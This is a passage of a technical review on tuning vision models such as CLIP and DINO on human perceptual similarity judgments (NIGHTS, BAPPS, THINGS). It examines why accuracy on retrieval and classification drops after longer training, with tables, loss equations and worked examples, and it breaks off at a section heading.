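*Beginning with You*, by Hu, Zhao and their co-authors, reports the most severe loss, in an ordinary CLIP model tuned on NIGHTS for comparison. The model's agreement with human judgments on validation triplets reached 91%, but it became much worse at matching images with text. On the COCO dataset, it ranked the right caption first for 14.2% of images before tuning and 1.3% afterwards. Its accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with category names, without task-specific training, fell to near chance.

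This collapse is far larger than the loss Sundaram and colleagues reported for their CLIP model, which averaged only half a point across the natural datasets, but the two tests measure different things. CLIP's text matching works only if image vectors stay close to the vectors of their captions, and the NIGHTS loss compares images only with other images. If training rotated every image vector in the same way, the distances between images would stay the same and a newly trained linear classifier could do as well as before, but the images would no longer line up with their captions. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the image features lost information about categories, though anyone who tunes a CLIP model this way should test its text matching separately.

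The training also differed. Hu, Zhao and their co-authors updated the attention layers' query, key and value matrices directly, while Sundaram and colleagues added small LoRA corrections. The original CLIP had also learned from far more data.

By contrast, their model that trained on NIGHTS first beat the one that started from random weights on 23 of 29 classification datasets. These included Flowers102 (26.7% accuracy against 18.7%) and Pets (17.2% against 11.6%), the same two datasets on which Sundaram and colleagues saw consistent losses. Starting on NIGHTS therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning fine-grained categories later.

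### Reading images from brain activity

The tuned backbones have been most successful outside ordinary computer vision. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used them with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, to identify which picture a person had seen. Ten people saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The team trained a network to turn each recording into a vector close to the frozen backbone's vector for the same picture. They then searched for the nearest match among 200 new pictures, where a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

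Every tuned backbone did better than its original version with all four EEG networks tested. With one of these networks, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 41.9% for DINOv2 and from 46.0% to 54.2% for DINO. These figures are averages over five training runs, so they are stronger evidence than many of the single scores in the original paper.

The advantage was much smaller when the network had to decode recordings from a person it hadn't trained on. CLIP still improved from 7.9% to 11.4%, but DINO rose only from 11.4% to 11.5%, and the combined model fell from 12.9% to 12.8%.

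Rajabi and colleagues also tried gLocal, which adjusts a model's features using THINGS judgments, and Harmonization, which trains a model to rely on the image regions that people find important. Both did about as well as the original models and sometimes better, but neither matched the NIGHTS-tuned backbones. The team argues that this is because NIGHTS captures people's early impressions, since a tenth of a second gives them time to register shape, orientation and colour. This agrees with the mid-level hypothesis, but the methods differ in more than their data. gLocal applies only a linear transformation and tries to keep each image's neighbourhood intact, so it changes the features less. The test also involves searching by distance, which NIGHTS-tuned models tend to do well.

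### DreamSim as a stand-in for human judgment

Other researchers use DreamSim, the combined model tuned on NIGHTS, in place of human similarity judgments. For example, *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) uses it as a proxy for perceptual similarity when comparing brains and neural networks.

Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, used DreamSim's output as a training target. They started with models that predict a person's brain activity, as measured in a scanner, from the picture the person is looking at. They then tuned these models to predict similar activity for pictures that DreamSim rates as similar. A second term in the loss penalized departures from the original model's predictions.

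Even with that safeguard, accuracy at predicting brain activity fell by an average of 7.1% across eight participants, while the average correlation with each person's own similarity judgments rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Chong and colleagues report an average gain in agreement of 119%, but the rise from 0.19 to 0.29 is only about 50%. The larger figure probably averages each participant's percentage gain, which gives great weight to people whose models started near zero. When Chong and colleagues first adapted DreamSim to each person's judgments, the correlation rose to 0.38 and the loss of accuracy grew to 9.2%.

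DreamSim is an imperfect substitute for people. When participants arranged photographs of varied scenes by similarity, DreamSim's correlation with their judgments was about 0.25. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* tests a different limitation by specifying in words which kind of similarity matters. DreamSim gives each image one fixed vector, so it can't change its answer when the question changes from colour to pose. On the paper's odd-one-out test, it chose correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with 46.2% for LPIPS and 65.0% for a model trained to take the wording into account.

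## Is the decline overfitting, or the loss of features the judgments do not test?

Sundaram and colleagues describe the drop in retrieval after about 1,000 steps as overfitting, but over-specialisation could also explain it. Related experiments favour over-specialisation, though none tested how the number of perceptual fine-tuning steps affects transfer.

### What each explanation predicts

The clearest difference between the two explanations is in the expected accuracy on unseen NIGHTS triplets. If ordinary overfitting causes the decline, this accuracy should start to fall at about the same time as retrieval performance. A larger training set should delay the decline, because the peculiarities of individual triplets matter less in a larger sample. Choosing the checkpoint by validation score should also avoid most of the harm.

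If over-specialisation causes the decline, accuracy on unseen triplets should hold steady or rise while retrieval performance falls. More triplets of the same kind wouldn't help much, since they would leave the same properties untested. A model can also over-specialise and overfit in the same run. It might begin to lose useful detail at step 1,000 and to memorise triplets at step 4,000.

A small fall in accuracy would be hard to detect. With 1,824 test triplets and accuracy near 95%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way. Tracking the loss on the same triplets would also help, because the loss rises as the gaps between distances shrink below the margin, even if every choice is still correct.

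For the classification tests, Sundaram and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, before ordinary overfitting would make that loss rise. These checkpoints still did worse than the original backbones at recognizing flowers, pets and scenes in every comparison, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation for the drop in classification performance. The retrieval decline could still have a different cause, since that curve may include models trained well past their best validation loss.

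### Light and heavy training on BAPPS

The study that introduced LPIPS contains an early example of training that helps more with new judgments of the same kind than with judgments of another kind. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on BAPPS in several ways, including one they call calibration and another that tunes the full network. In calibration, they froze the pretrained network and learned one non-negative weight per channel, so training could only turn existing features up or down. AlexNet, a small convolutional network, has 1,152 of these weights. In full tuning, they started from the same pretrained network and updated all the weights.

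They tested the results on two kinds of image patch. Some came from new photographs with the same types of distortion as the training set. The others were outputs of real image-processing methods, which enlarge low-resolution images, fill in missing video frames, remove blur from video or add colour to black-and-white pictures. The table gives the percentage agreement with people's votes. People would score only 82.6% on the familiar distortions and 69.5% on the real outputs, because they often disagree with each other.

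| Network | Familiar distortions, original | Calibrated | Fully tuned | Real outputs, original | Calibrated | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.8 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| SqueezeNet | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| VGG | 75.7 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 64.0 |

Full tuning gave all three networks their best scores on familiar distortions, even though the test photographs came from a different collection. Ordinary overfitting would be expected to lower scores on new photographs. On the real outputs, however, full tuning did worse than calibration for all three networks.

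Zhang and colleagues conclude that full tuning lowers transfer performance. Fully tuned networks did score lower than calibrated ones, but only AlexNet fell below its own original score. Its loss came mostly from the enlarged images, where its score dropped from 71.7% to 69.1%. On real outputs, the differences between calibration and full tuning are at most one point and have no error bars.

The result resembles over-specialisation on a small scale. However, both tests measure similarity judgments, so they don't show what happened to classification or retrieval. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed schedule of ten epochs, or about 30,000 steps at their batch size of 50. They varied the number of trainable weights but not the length of training.

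### The same agreement with people, very different transfer

A stronger demonstration comes from THINGS, a dataset of odd-one-out choices among different kinds of object. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) froze several vision models and learned a linear map for each one's features. It replaces each feature vector x with Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a fixed shift. They fitted the map in several ways that differ mainly in how much of the original feature space they preserve.

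All versions share a loss for predicting human choices. For three images, let S₁₂, S₁₃ and S₂₃ be the similarities of the three pairs after the transformation. The person's odd-one-out choice leaves one pair as the most similar. The model gives that pair the probability

p(chosen pair) = exp(S of chosen pair) / (exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃))

The alignment loss, L_align, is the average of −log p over all triplets. It is low when the model gives high probability to the pairs that people chose.

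The naive map minimises

L_align + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty guards against ordinary overfitting by keeping the entries small. It takes no account of the original features, so if a feature doesn't help to predict the judgments, the cheapest option is to shrink it towards zero.

The gLocal map minimises

(1 − α)L_align + αL_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

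Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and c is the average of the diagonal entries of W. The last term therefore pulls the map towards a uniform rescaling of the original features. Uniform rescaling doesn't change cosine distances, so a feature that the judgments don't test tends to keep its relative size.

L_local preserves each image's neighbourhood, and α sets its weight. For m images from ImageNet, it turns the similarities between image i and all the others into probabilities, once with the original features (q_ij) and once with the transformed ones (r_ij). Close neighbours get high probabilities. The term is then

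L_local = −(1 / (m² − m)) Σ q_ij log r_ij

with the sum running over all pairs of different images. The loss is high if two images were close neighbours originally and the map moves them apart relative to other images.

The next table compares the original features of three CLIP models with both maps. Human alignment is the percentage of correct odd-one-out choices on held-out triplets, where guessing would give 33%. Five-shot accuracy is the average over six classification datasets, with five training examples per class. WIT and LAION-2B are the captioned image collections the models trained on.

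| CLIP model | Features | Human alignment | Five-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, WIT | Original | 52.78% | 53.05% |
| | Naive | 59.92% | 41.20% |
| | gLocal | 59.89% | 55.01% |
| ViT-L/14, WIT | Original | 46.71% | 67.71% |
| | Naive | 60.13% | 47.62% |
| | gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | Original | 47.50% | 71.10% |
| | Naive | 60.47% | 50.71% |
| | gLocal | 60.38% | 72.27% |

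For the ViT-L/14 model trained on WIT, the two maps differ by less than a tenth of a point in human alignment and by more than 22 points in five-shot accuracy. The other models show the same pattern. Human alignment is therefore a poor predictor of how well the features will transfer, unless we also know what happened to the rest of the feature space.

The naive map learned something general about human judgments but lost much of the information the classifiers used, so ordinary overfitting can't explain its poor transfer. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted and tested the map on separate sets of the 1,854 THINGS objects, so the held-out triplets contained new objects. The map also improved agreement with people on three other similarity datasets. On one of them, the correlation for the same ViT-L/14 model rose from 0.363 to 0.732, which matched gLocal's result.

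Muttenthaler and colleagues attributed the damage to changes in which images lie closest to each other. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they found the nearest neighbour in the original features and checked whether it was still the nearest after the transformation. The nearest neighbour stayed the same for 76.3% of images with gLocal but only 12.2% with the naive map. With the penalty towards cI but without L_local, it stayed the same for 73.7%. Most of the difference therefore came from changing what the penalty pulls the weights towards.

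They also split the features into the ten directions along which images vary most and the remaining 758. The gLocal features resembled the naive ones in the top ten directions but were closer to the original features in the rest. This fits the idea that the judgments determine a few broad distinctions and leave most of the finer structure untested. Unless something preserves that structure, fitting the judgments can change it a great deal without affecting the human alignment score.

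Transfer sometimes improved. In anomaly detection, where a model must spot images that don't belong to a given class, the naive map raised the average score of the WIT-trained ViT-L/14 from 90.16 to 92.79, though gLocal raised it further, to 95.19. Removing fine detail can help with a task that mainly needs broad categories. But for the model trained on LAION-2B, the naive map lowered the score from 94.79 to 93.09.

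gLocal doesn't guarantee good transfer either. It improved few-shot learning for CLIP models on average, but often made it worse for networks trained only to classify ImageNet. For VGG-16, five-shot accuracy on textures fell from 45.39% to 38.01%. The comparison with the naive map also has a possible confound, because L_local uses ImageNet images and two of the six few-shot datasets come from ImageNet.

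The experiment differs from perceptual fine-tuning on NIGHTS in that it varied regularisation rather than the number of steps, used judgments about broad categories, and changed only the final features. It shows that over-specialisation can be severe with no loss of accuracy on unseen judgments, but not whether this happens to NIGHTS-tuned models after 1,000 steps.

### A two-feature example

A model can improve on the judgments and get worse at retrieval. Suppose, for example, that a model describes each photograph of a flower with two numbers, one for layout and one for species detail, and the judgments test only layout. The distance between two photographs is the straight-line distance between their pairs of numbers.

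The query photograph is at (0, 0). A second photograph, of the same species in a slightly different layout, is at (0.3, 0), and a third, of another species in the same layout as the query, is at (0, 1). The second photograph is the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 1 for the third.

Now suppose fine-tuning changes the weights on these features from (1, 1) to (2, 0.1). The layout difference grows from 0.3 to 0.6, and the species difference shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The nearest neighbour is now the wrong species, at a distance of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the right species.

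This change would improve the score on the judgments. If one variation is 0.04 closer to the reference in layout than the other, the gap is smaller than the 0.05 margin in the hinge loss. Doubling the layout weight raises the gap to 0.08, which exceeds the margin. The images in a triplet may also differ slightly in species detail in ways unrelated to the human choice, and shrinking that feature stops those differences from causing errors. Both improvements also apply to unseen triplets, so the score on a validation set of the same kind of judgments would only improve.

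With cosine distance, increasing the layout feature reduces the share of the distance that comes from species, even if the species weight stays the same.

Which details go untested depends on the dataset. When Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at nearest neighbours under the naive map, it seemed to have discarded pose, colour and the number of objects, all of which vary in NIGHTS triplets. Training on THINGS can therefore lose information that NIGHTS measures. Training on NIGHTS may also lose some of the category information that THINGS measures.

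### What a linear classifier can recover

In the two-feature example, the model hasn't lost any information. Anyone who knows the new weights can recover the original values by dividing the layout value by 2 and the species value by 0.1. A map that can be undone is called invertible, and it changes how easy information is to use without destroying it. If the species weight had fallen to exactly zero, every photograph would have the same species value, and nobody could recover the original ones.

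A linear classifier can undo an invertible rescaling by adjusting its weights, but nearest-neighbour search can't. Suppose the classifier originally computed u × layout + v × species. If fine-tuning doubles layout and divides species by 10, the classifier gets the same score by using u/2 in place of u and 10v in place of v.

In practice, the classifier can learn those larger weights only if it has enough data and the penalty on large weights is weak enough. Most training methods penalise squared weights, so a weight ten times as large incurs a hundred times the penalty. Strong penalties help when examples are scarce, but they also make small features harder to use. Muttenthaler and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with this kind of penalty and only a few examples per class. The naive map could therefore have lowered accuracy by 20 points even if most of the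 information was still present.

Rescaling is a less convincing explanation for the classification losses after training on NIGHTS. Sundaram and colleagues also used logistic regression, but they chose the penalty strength by cross-validation, from settings that spanned a factor of a million. If the features shrink tenfold, a penalty a hundred times weaker compensates. The range of settings should usually have been wide enough for that, yet accuracy on natural photographs still fell.

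Some features may have shrunk by much more than a factor of ten, or the training sets may have been too small for the classifier to use the shrunken features well. LoRA can also do more than rescale the final features, because later layers process its changes nonlinearly. This can destroy information or leave it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The two-feature example is therefore a better model for the decline in retrieval than for every loss in classification.

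### How stopping early preserves features

Training for fewer steps can have an effect similar to a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. The simplest case is a single weight w that starts at w₀, while the judgments favour the value w*. Take a quadratic loss:

loss = (s/2)(w − w*)²

The number s measures how strongly the judgments constrain this weight. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight by ηs(w* − w) at each step. If ηs is between 0 and 1, every step leaves a fraction 1 − ηs of the remaining distance, so the share of the original distance covered after t steps is

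1 − (1 − ηs)^t

The table compares a weight that the judgments constrain strongly with one that they constrain a hundred times less.

| Steps | Strongly constrained, ηs = 0.01 | Weakly constrained, ηs = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 63% |

After 100 steps, the strongly constrained weight has made most of its change, and the weakly constrained weight has barely moved. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, almost all the change is in the weakly constrained weight. The fit to the judgments improves only slightly during these steps, but the features can change a lot.

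To apply these numbers to the flower photographs, suppose the layout weight is strongly constrained and moves from 1 towards 2, while the species weight is weakly constrained and moves from 1 towards 0.1. After 100 steps, the weights are about 1.63 and 0.99. The photograph of the same species is at a distance of 0.49 and the other at 0.99, so retrieval still works. After 10,000 steps, the weights are about 2 and 0.43. The distances are now 0.60 and 0.43, so retrieval fails. It starts to fail after roughly 5,900 steps.

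Adding an explicit penalty (λ/2)(w − w₀)² to the loss has a similar effect to stopping early. If we train to convergence with this penalty, the weight covers a share s/(s + λ) of the distance. Setting λ to 1/(ηt) gives 50% and 1% for the two weights at t = 100, compared with 63% and 1% from stopping early. With either method, a weight stays near its starting point unless the loss on the judgments depends strongly on it.

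In the THINGS experiment, gLocal's penalty pulls the map towards a rescaled copy of the original features, which is similar to stopping early. The naive penalty pulls weights towards zero, so a weight that the judgments barely constrain moves away from its original value. If the analogy holds, a short run on NIGHTS behaves more like gLocal, and a long run protects the original features less.

This is only a model of the effect. Real perceptual fine-tuning uses a hinge loss, a network with many interacting weights, and LoRA. It also uses Adam, whose rescaling speeds up weights with small gradients, so the separation between early and late changes could be much weaker than in the table. The model also doesn't imply that transfer has to decline. Transfer declines only if the late changes harm features that the other task needs.

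### Feature distortion

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes features unevenly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on frozen features. It tested each method on new images similar to the training images and on images that differed from them systematically. In one dataset, the bears in the training set were black bears and sloth bears, while those in the shifted test set were brown bears and polar bears.

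Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like the training set, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, but only 59.3% on the shifted images, compared with 66.2%. This is the pattern of over-specialisation, in which performance improves on unseen examples of the training task and falls elsewhere.

Kumar and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why fine-tuning can hurt accuracy on images unlike the training images. The model's prediction is v·Bx, where the matrix B turns an image x into features and the vector v, called the head, turns the features into an answer. The gradient for B contains the training images as a factor, so training doesn't change how B acts on directions orthogonal to all of them. Fine-tuning therefore changes some features and leaves others as they were, and a head that fits the changed features gives wrong answers for the rest.

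The head usually starts with random weights, so its outputs are poor at first and the features change a lot to compensate. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts far from its best value, the error on shifted data stays above a fixed lower limit throughout training. Their remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune everything. This raised average accuracy on shifted images to 68.9%, and in the dataset with the bears it moved the features only about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

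Stopping early helped much less. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way. They also cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which accuracy on the training distribution kept rising during fine-tuning while accuracy on shifted data levelled off.

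The central mechanism in this account doesn't apply directly to perceptual fine-tuning. The hinge loss compares distances between features without a head, so there is no randomly initialized head for the features to compensate for. In the classification tests on NIGHTS-tuned backbones, the linear classifiers were trained after the features had changed, which removes the mismatch between old and new features that Kumar and colleagues describe. Retrieval on DeepFashion2 also stayed above the original model's level at every training length, while their theory predicts worse results than frozen features throughout training.

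Fine-tuning could still move two pictures of the same garment further apart if it changes the features of one type of photograph more than those of the other. NIGHTS consists of generated images, while DeepFashion2 compares consumers' photographs with shop photographs. This is a guess, and the original study measured a modest effect. In the dataset with the bears, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training set and 0.0167 for shifted ones.

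### Hard triplets late in training

Another hypothesis is that the decline comes from the few triplets that still contribute to the hinge loss late in training. If 5% of the training triplets are still below the margin, a batch of 16 contains 0.8 of them on average, and 44% of batches contain none.

These few triplets may not be typical. NIGHTS has only unanimous labels, so most of these triplets probably aren't labeled by mistake. But a triplet can be hard because people relied on a property that the features barely represent, and fitting it may require a large change that affects many other images. Adam's rescaling could make this worse, because it prevents updates from shrinking in proportion to the number of triplets that still contribute.

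This hypothesis is about where the late changes come from, so it is compatible with both ordinary overfitting and over-specialisation. If the model memorises the remaining triplets, its accuracy on unseen judgments should fall. If it instead learns a real but narrow property from them, that accuracy could rise while performance on other tasks falls.

The hinge loss may also protect the features. A loss that never reaches zero would keep pushing images apart even in triplets the model already orders correctly by a wide gap. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed-margin loss in preliminary work on BAPPS and got better results by training a small network to predict the human vote from the two distances. They don't report how the choice affected other tasks, so it isn't clear which kind of loss preserves more of the features.

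### What the step curve can and cannot separate

The published curve rules out some simple explanations of the decline. Retrieval performance rises before it falls, so fine-tuning can't do more harm than good to this task from the first step. Performance also stays above its level before fine-tuning, so long training doesn't destroy the features that retrieval uses, at least within the range that Sundaram and colleagues tested.

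The curve doesn't show whether the decline is ordinary overfitting or over-specialisation, or which mechanism causes it. Shrinking features, uneven changes and a few hard triplets could each produce an early gain followed by a partial loss. The table lists what each explanation predicts for unseen judgments and a further test that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Accuracy on unseen NIGHTS judgments after the retrieval peak | Further test |
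|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | Falls | Train on more triplets and check whether the decline starts later |
| Shrinking of untested features | Holds or rises | Learn a new linear map for clothing photographs on top of the late features and check whether retrieval recovers |
| Feature distortion | Holds or rises | Compare how far features move for NIGHTS images, consumer photographs and shop photographs |
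| Dependence on hard triplets | Either | Use a loss to which every triplet keeps contributing and check whether the decline changes |

Measuring accuracy requires no new data, because NIGHTS already has a test set. Anyone who repeats the step experiment can measure it on the same saved models they use for retrieval.

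## Does longer training also hurt transfer elsewhere in vision?

In some settings it does. Several groups trained a vision network on one task, tested it on another during training, and found that performance on the second task rose and then fell while performance on the first kept improving. None of them varied how long a pretrained backbone trains on human similarity judgments, so their experiments can show that the retrieval curve on NIGHTS is not unusual, but they can't explain it. In other experiments, longer or better training kept improving transfer.

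### Too much training on a source task

In *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021) trained classifiers on one group of categories (the source task) and then retrained them on another (the target task). They split CIFAR-100 into 65 classes of living things for the source and 35 classes of non-living things for the target, so that the two groups had no similar classes. For Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, they used 65 non-living classes as the source and 35 living ones as the target. They used a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, for most of the experiments and repeated the CIFAR-100 test with VGG16.

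Each source run started from random weights and lasted 200 epochs, with a checkpoint saved every ten. To transfer a checkpoint, the researchers replaced its final layer with a random one and trained the network on as few as ten images per target class. Five source runs and five samples of target images gave 25 results per checkpoint. On both datasets, an earlier checkpoint led to higher median accuracy on the target task than the checkpoint with the best source accuracy.

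Gutstein and colleagues also used the same classes as both source and target. They took a network that had reached its best accuracy on 65 classes, removed its final layer, and retrained it on ten images from each of those classes. It did worse than a network trained from random weights on the same images. They conclude that long training had reduced the network's general ability to learn, since a network that was merely too specialised in its source task should have relearned that task easily.

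This limits what we can conclude from the study about perceptual fine-tuning. The DeepFashion2 clothing test involves no training after fine-tuning, so a loss of ability to learn can't have caused the decline there.

The study's other experiments separate the amount of training from the variety of the data. Long source training did no harm with Caltech101, which has only about 50 images per class. The harm also disappeared when Gutstein and colleagues cut the Tiny ImageNet source set from 500 images per class to 50, but it came back when they showed each remaining image ten times per epoch. At their batch size of 128, the small set gives about 5,000 updates in 200 epochs and the repeated set about 51,000, so the number of updates mattered more than the number of different images.

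The drops in target accuracy coincided with cuts to the learning rate, which originally came at epochs 60, 120 and 160. When Gutstein and colleagues delayed those cuts to epochs 100, 160 and 180, the drops came later too. This makes it less clear that a falling learning rate would have softened the decline on NIGHTS.

### Frozen features peak before the end of pretraining

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, saved checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They tested each checkpoint both with frozen features and a new classifier, and after further training of the whole network. The test with frozen features is closer to the one on NIGHTS.

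In a small example, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was transferred to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Between epochs 5 and 200 of CIFAR-10 training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.24% to 95.32%, but its accuracy on MNIST with frozen features fell from 96.47% to 88.47%. When the whole network was trained on MNIST, the epoch-200 checkpoint did slightly better than the epoch-5 checkpoint, at 99.46% compared with 99.30%.

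Their main experiments used ImageNet and nine target datasets, and the frozen features again usually performed best before the end of pretraining. They also used the ResNet-50 checkpoints in a system that matches photographs with captions. The last two columns show how often the right match ranked first.

| Pretraining epoch | ImageNet accuracy | Caption found for an image | Image found for a caption |
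|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.44% | 9.88% | 3.84% |
| 60 | 70.78% | 10.64% | 3.89% |
| 70 | 75.63% | 12.28% | 5.20% |
| 80 | 75.76% | 11.04% | 4.84% |
| 90 | 76.06% | 10.82% | 4.58% |

Retrieval improved and then partly declined, as on NIGHTS, while accuracy on the source task kept rising. But retrieval peaked late, at epoch 70 of 90, soon after a cut in the learning rate at epoch 60, and the final model was still better at retrieval than the one from epoch 60. The cut seems to have helped at first, unlike in the experiments by Gutstein and colleagues.

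Some of the other evidence in the paper is weak. For Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, Deng and colleagues tested seven checkpoints from the last 60 epochs and concluded that the earlier ones were better. On an aircraft dataset, the accuracies in order were 44.47, 45.47, 43.97, 45.92, 44.69, 45.53 and 43.94%. They show no clear trend, and the best of seven noisy scores will usually beat the last one.

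The two studies also disagree about networks that keep training on the target. Gutstein and colleagues found that too much source training hurt these networks, while Deng and colleagues found that it generally helped. The amount of target data may explain this. Training on ten images per class can do little to correct features that fit the source too closely, and Deng and colleagues mostly used much larger datasets.

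An earlier study, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), found the same rise and fall with a larger change of subject. The study trained a ResNet-50 on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and then transferred it to CUB-200, a set of bird species. Accuracy on the birds rose sharply with early training on food and later fell, even though accuracy on unseen food photographs was still improving. This fits over-specialisation, since ordinary overfitting would have lowered accuracy on unseen food photographs too.

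### Better classifiers agree less with people

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse case, training networks on classification and testing how well they agree with people's perceptual judgments. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, they trained 722 networks on ImageNet and scored their features on BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches. (The first author is not the Kumar who led the study of feature distortion.) An untrained network scores 64.3 on BAPPS, and people score 73.9.

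Agreement with people rose with ImageNet accuracy at first and then fell, and the best scores came from classifiers with only 20% to 40% accuracy. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best BAPPS scores in the first few epochs, at 15% to 25% ImageNet accuracy. The vision transformers peaked at around epoch 60, at 40% to 50% accuracy. The table compares fully trained networks with the best checkpoint from a shorter run.

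| Network | BAPPS score after full training | Best score with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

ResNet-200's loss of 1.9 points is about a fifth of the gap between an untrained network's score and a person's. Ordinary overfitting to ImageNet can't explain the loss, because validation accuracy didn't fall during training in these experiments. The ResNets' BAPPS scores also fell in steps, with each drop coming when a cut in the learning rate made ImageNet accuracy jump.

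Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline. As ResNet-200 trained, its score fell while the difference between its distances to the nearer and farther patches stayed fairly constant. This is evidence against the idea that better classifiers learn to ignore distortions because distortions don't change what an image shows. Comparing whole images instead of matching positions raised the scores but didn't remove the decline. Training on fewer ImageNet classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but didn't close it. In a later summary, *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?*, Kumar and Cubuk (2022) still call the exact explanation a mystery.

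In one of their tests, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen features to predict BAPPS judgments, and ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. About half of the lead therefore came from how the readout weighted the features, and ResNet-200, the better classifier, still had much of the information it needed.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* also found that agreement with human ratings dropped with longer training. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues took their models from a public collection of more than 50,000. They checked whether larger distances between a model's features for an original and a distorted image went with larger differences in people's ratings.

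They attribute the drop to overfitting, but two of their results count against that explanation. Stronger regularisation, which usually limits overfitting, made agreement worse. And when they held the total number of images seen constant, using 13 million different images instead of 1.3 million made little difference, even though each image appeared a tenth as often. The total amount of training seems to matter more than the repetition, as in Gutstein and colleagues' experiment with repeated images.

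Both studies trained networks on categories, so neither shows that training on human judgments makes a network worse at recognising categories. The drop in classification performance after training on NIGHTS is separate evidence that it does.

### Human alignment and few-shot learning

Other studies compare finished models to test whether those that agree more with people also transfer better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that the relationship should be U-shaped, with the worst performance at medium alignment.

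Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this object or to that one?" Each answer carries one bit. The student's own sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions, so it misreads that fraction of the answers. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer as

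C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. If the two disagree on 10% of questions, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers tell it nothing. Beyond that point learning gets easier again, because a student that knows most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them. Disagreement on 90% of questions is as good as disagreement on 10%.

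To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the alignment of 491 ImageNet models using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They then trained classifiers on the models' features with between 1 and 80 examples per CIFAR-100 class. The most aligned models did best, the least aligned came next, and those near the average did worst. The same pattern appeared on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 48.1% accuracy, the five least aligned 38.1%, and the five nearest the average 26.9%.

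The data show a U-shape, but they support the theory less strongly. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, while the statistical test puts it at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not be 50%. The left side of the U may also reflect particular kinds of model. For example, all the BEiT models had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy, and their unusual pretraining could account for both. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy, and the relationship was weaker on clothing images and weaker still on handwritten digits.

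If the U-shape applied to a single model during fine-tuning, a model that began with low alignment would get worse and then better, and one that began near the middle would only improve. Instead, retrieval on DeepFashion2 got better and then worse.

Mehta and Bonner (2026) show in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* that a model can have high human alignment without learning fine distinctions. They took the main directions along which a pretrained network's features vary and split the ImageNet photographs at the median of each one. Three splits give eight groups, and the number of groups ranged from 2 to 64. They then trained networks from scratch to predict the groups.

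Networks trained on as few as eight groups matched THINGS judgments more closely than the same networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and more closely than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with groups based on handmade distinctions or on a dictionary's hierarchy of categories, so the effect doesn't depend on labels from a pretrained network.

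The study varied the labels, not the length of training, so it doesn't bear directly on the step curve. But a network can learn to sort images into eight groups without learning much about what separates two species of flower. That is consistent with the earlier finding that a linear map fitted to THINGS judgments could match people well and still transfer badly.

### Why a correlation across models doesn't predict the effect of tuning

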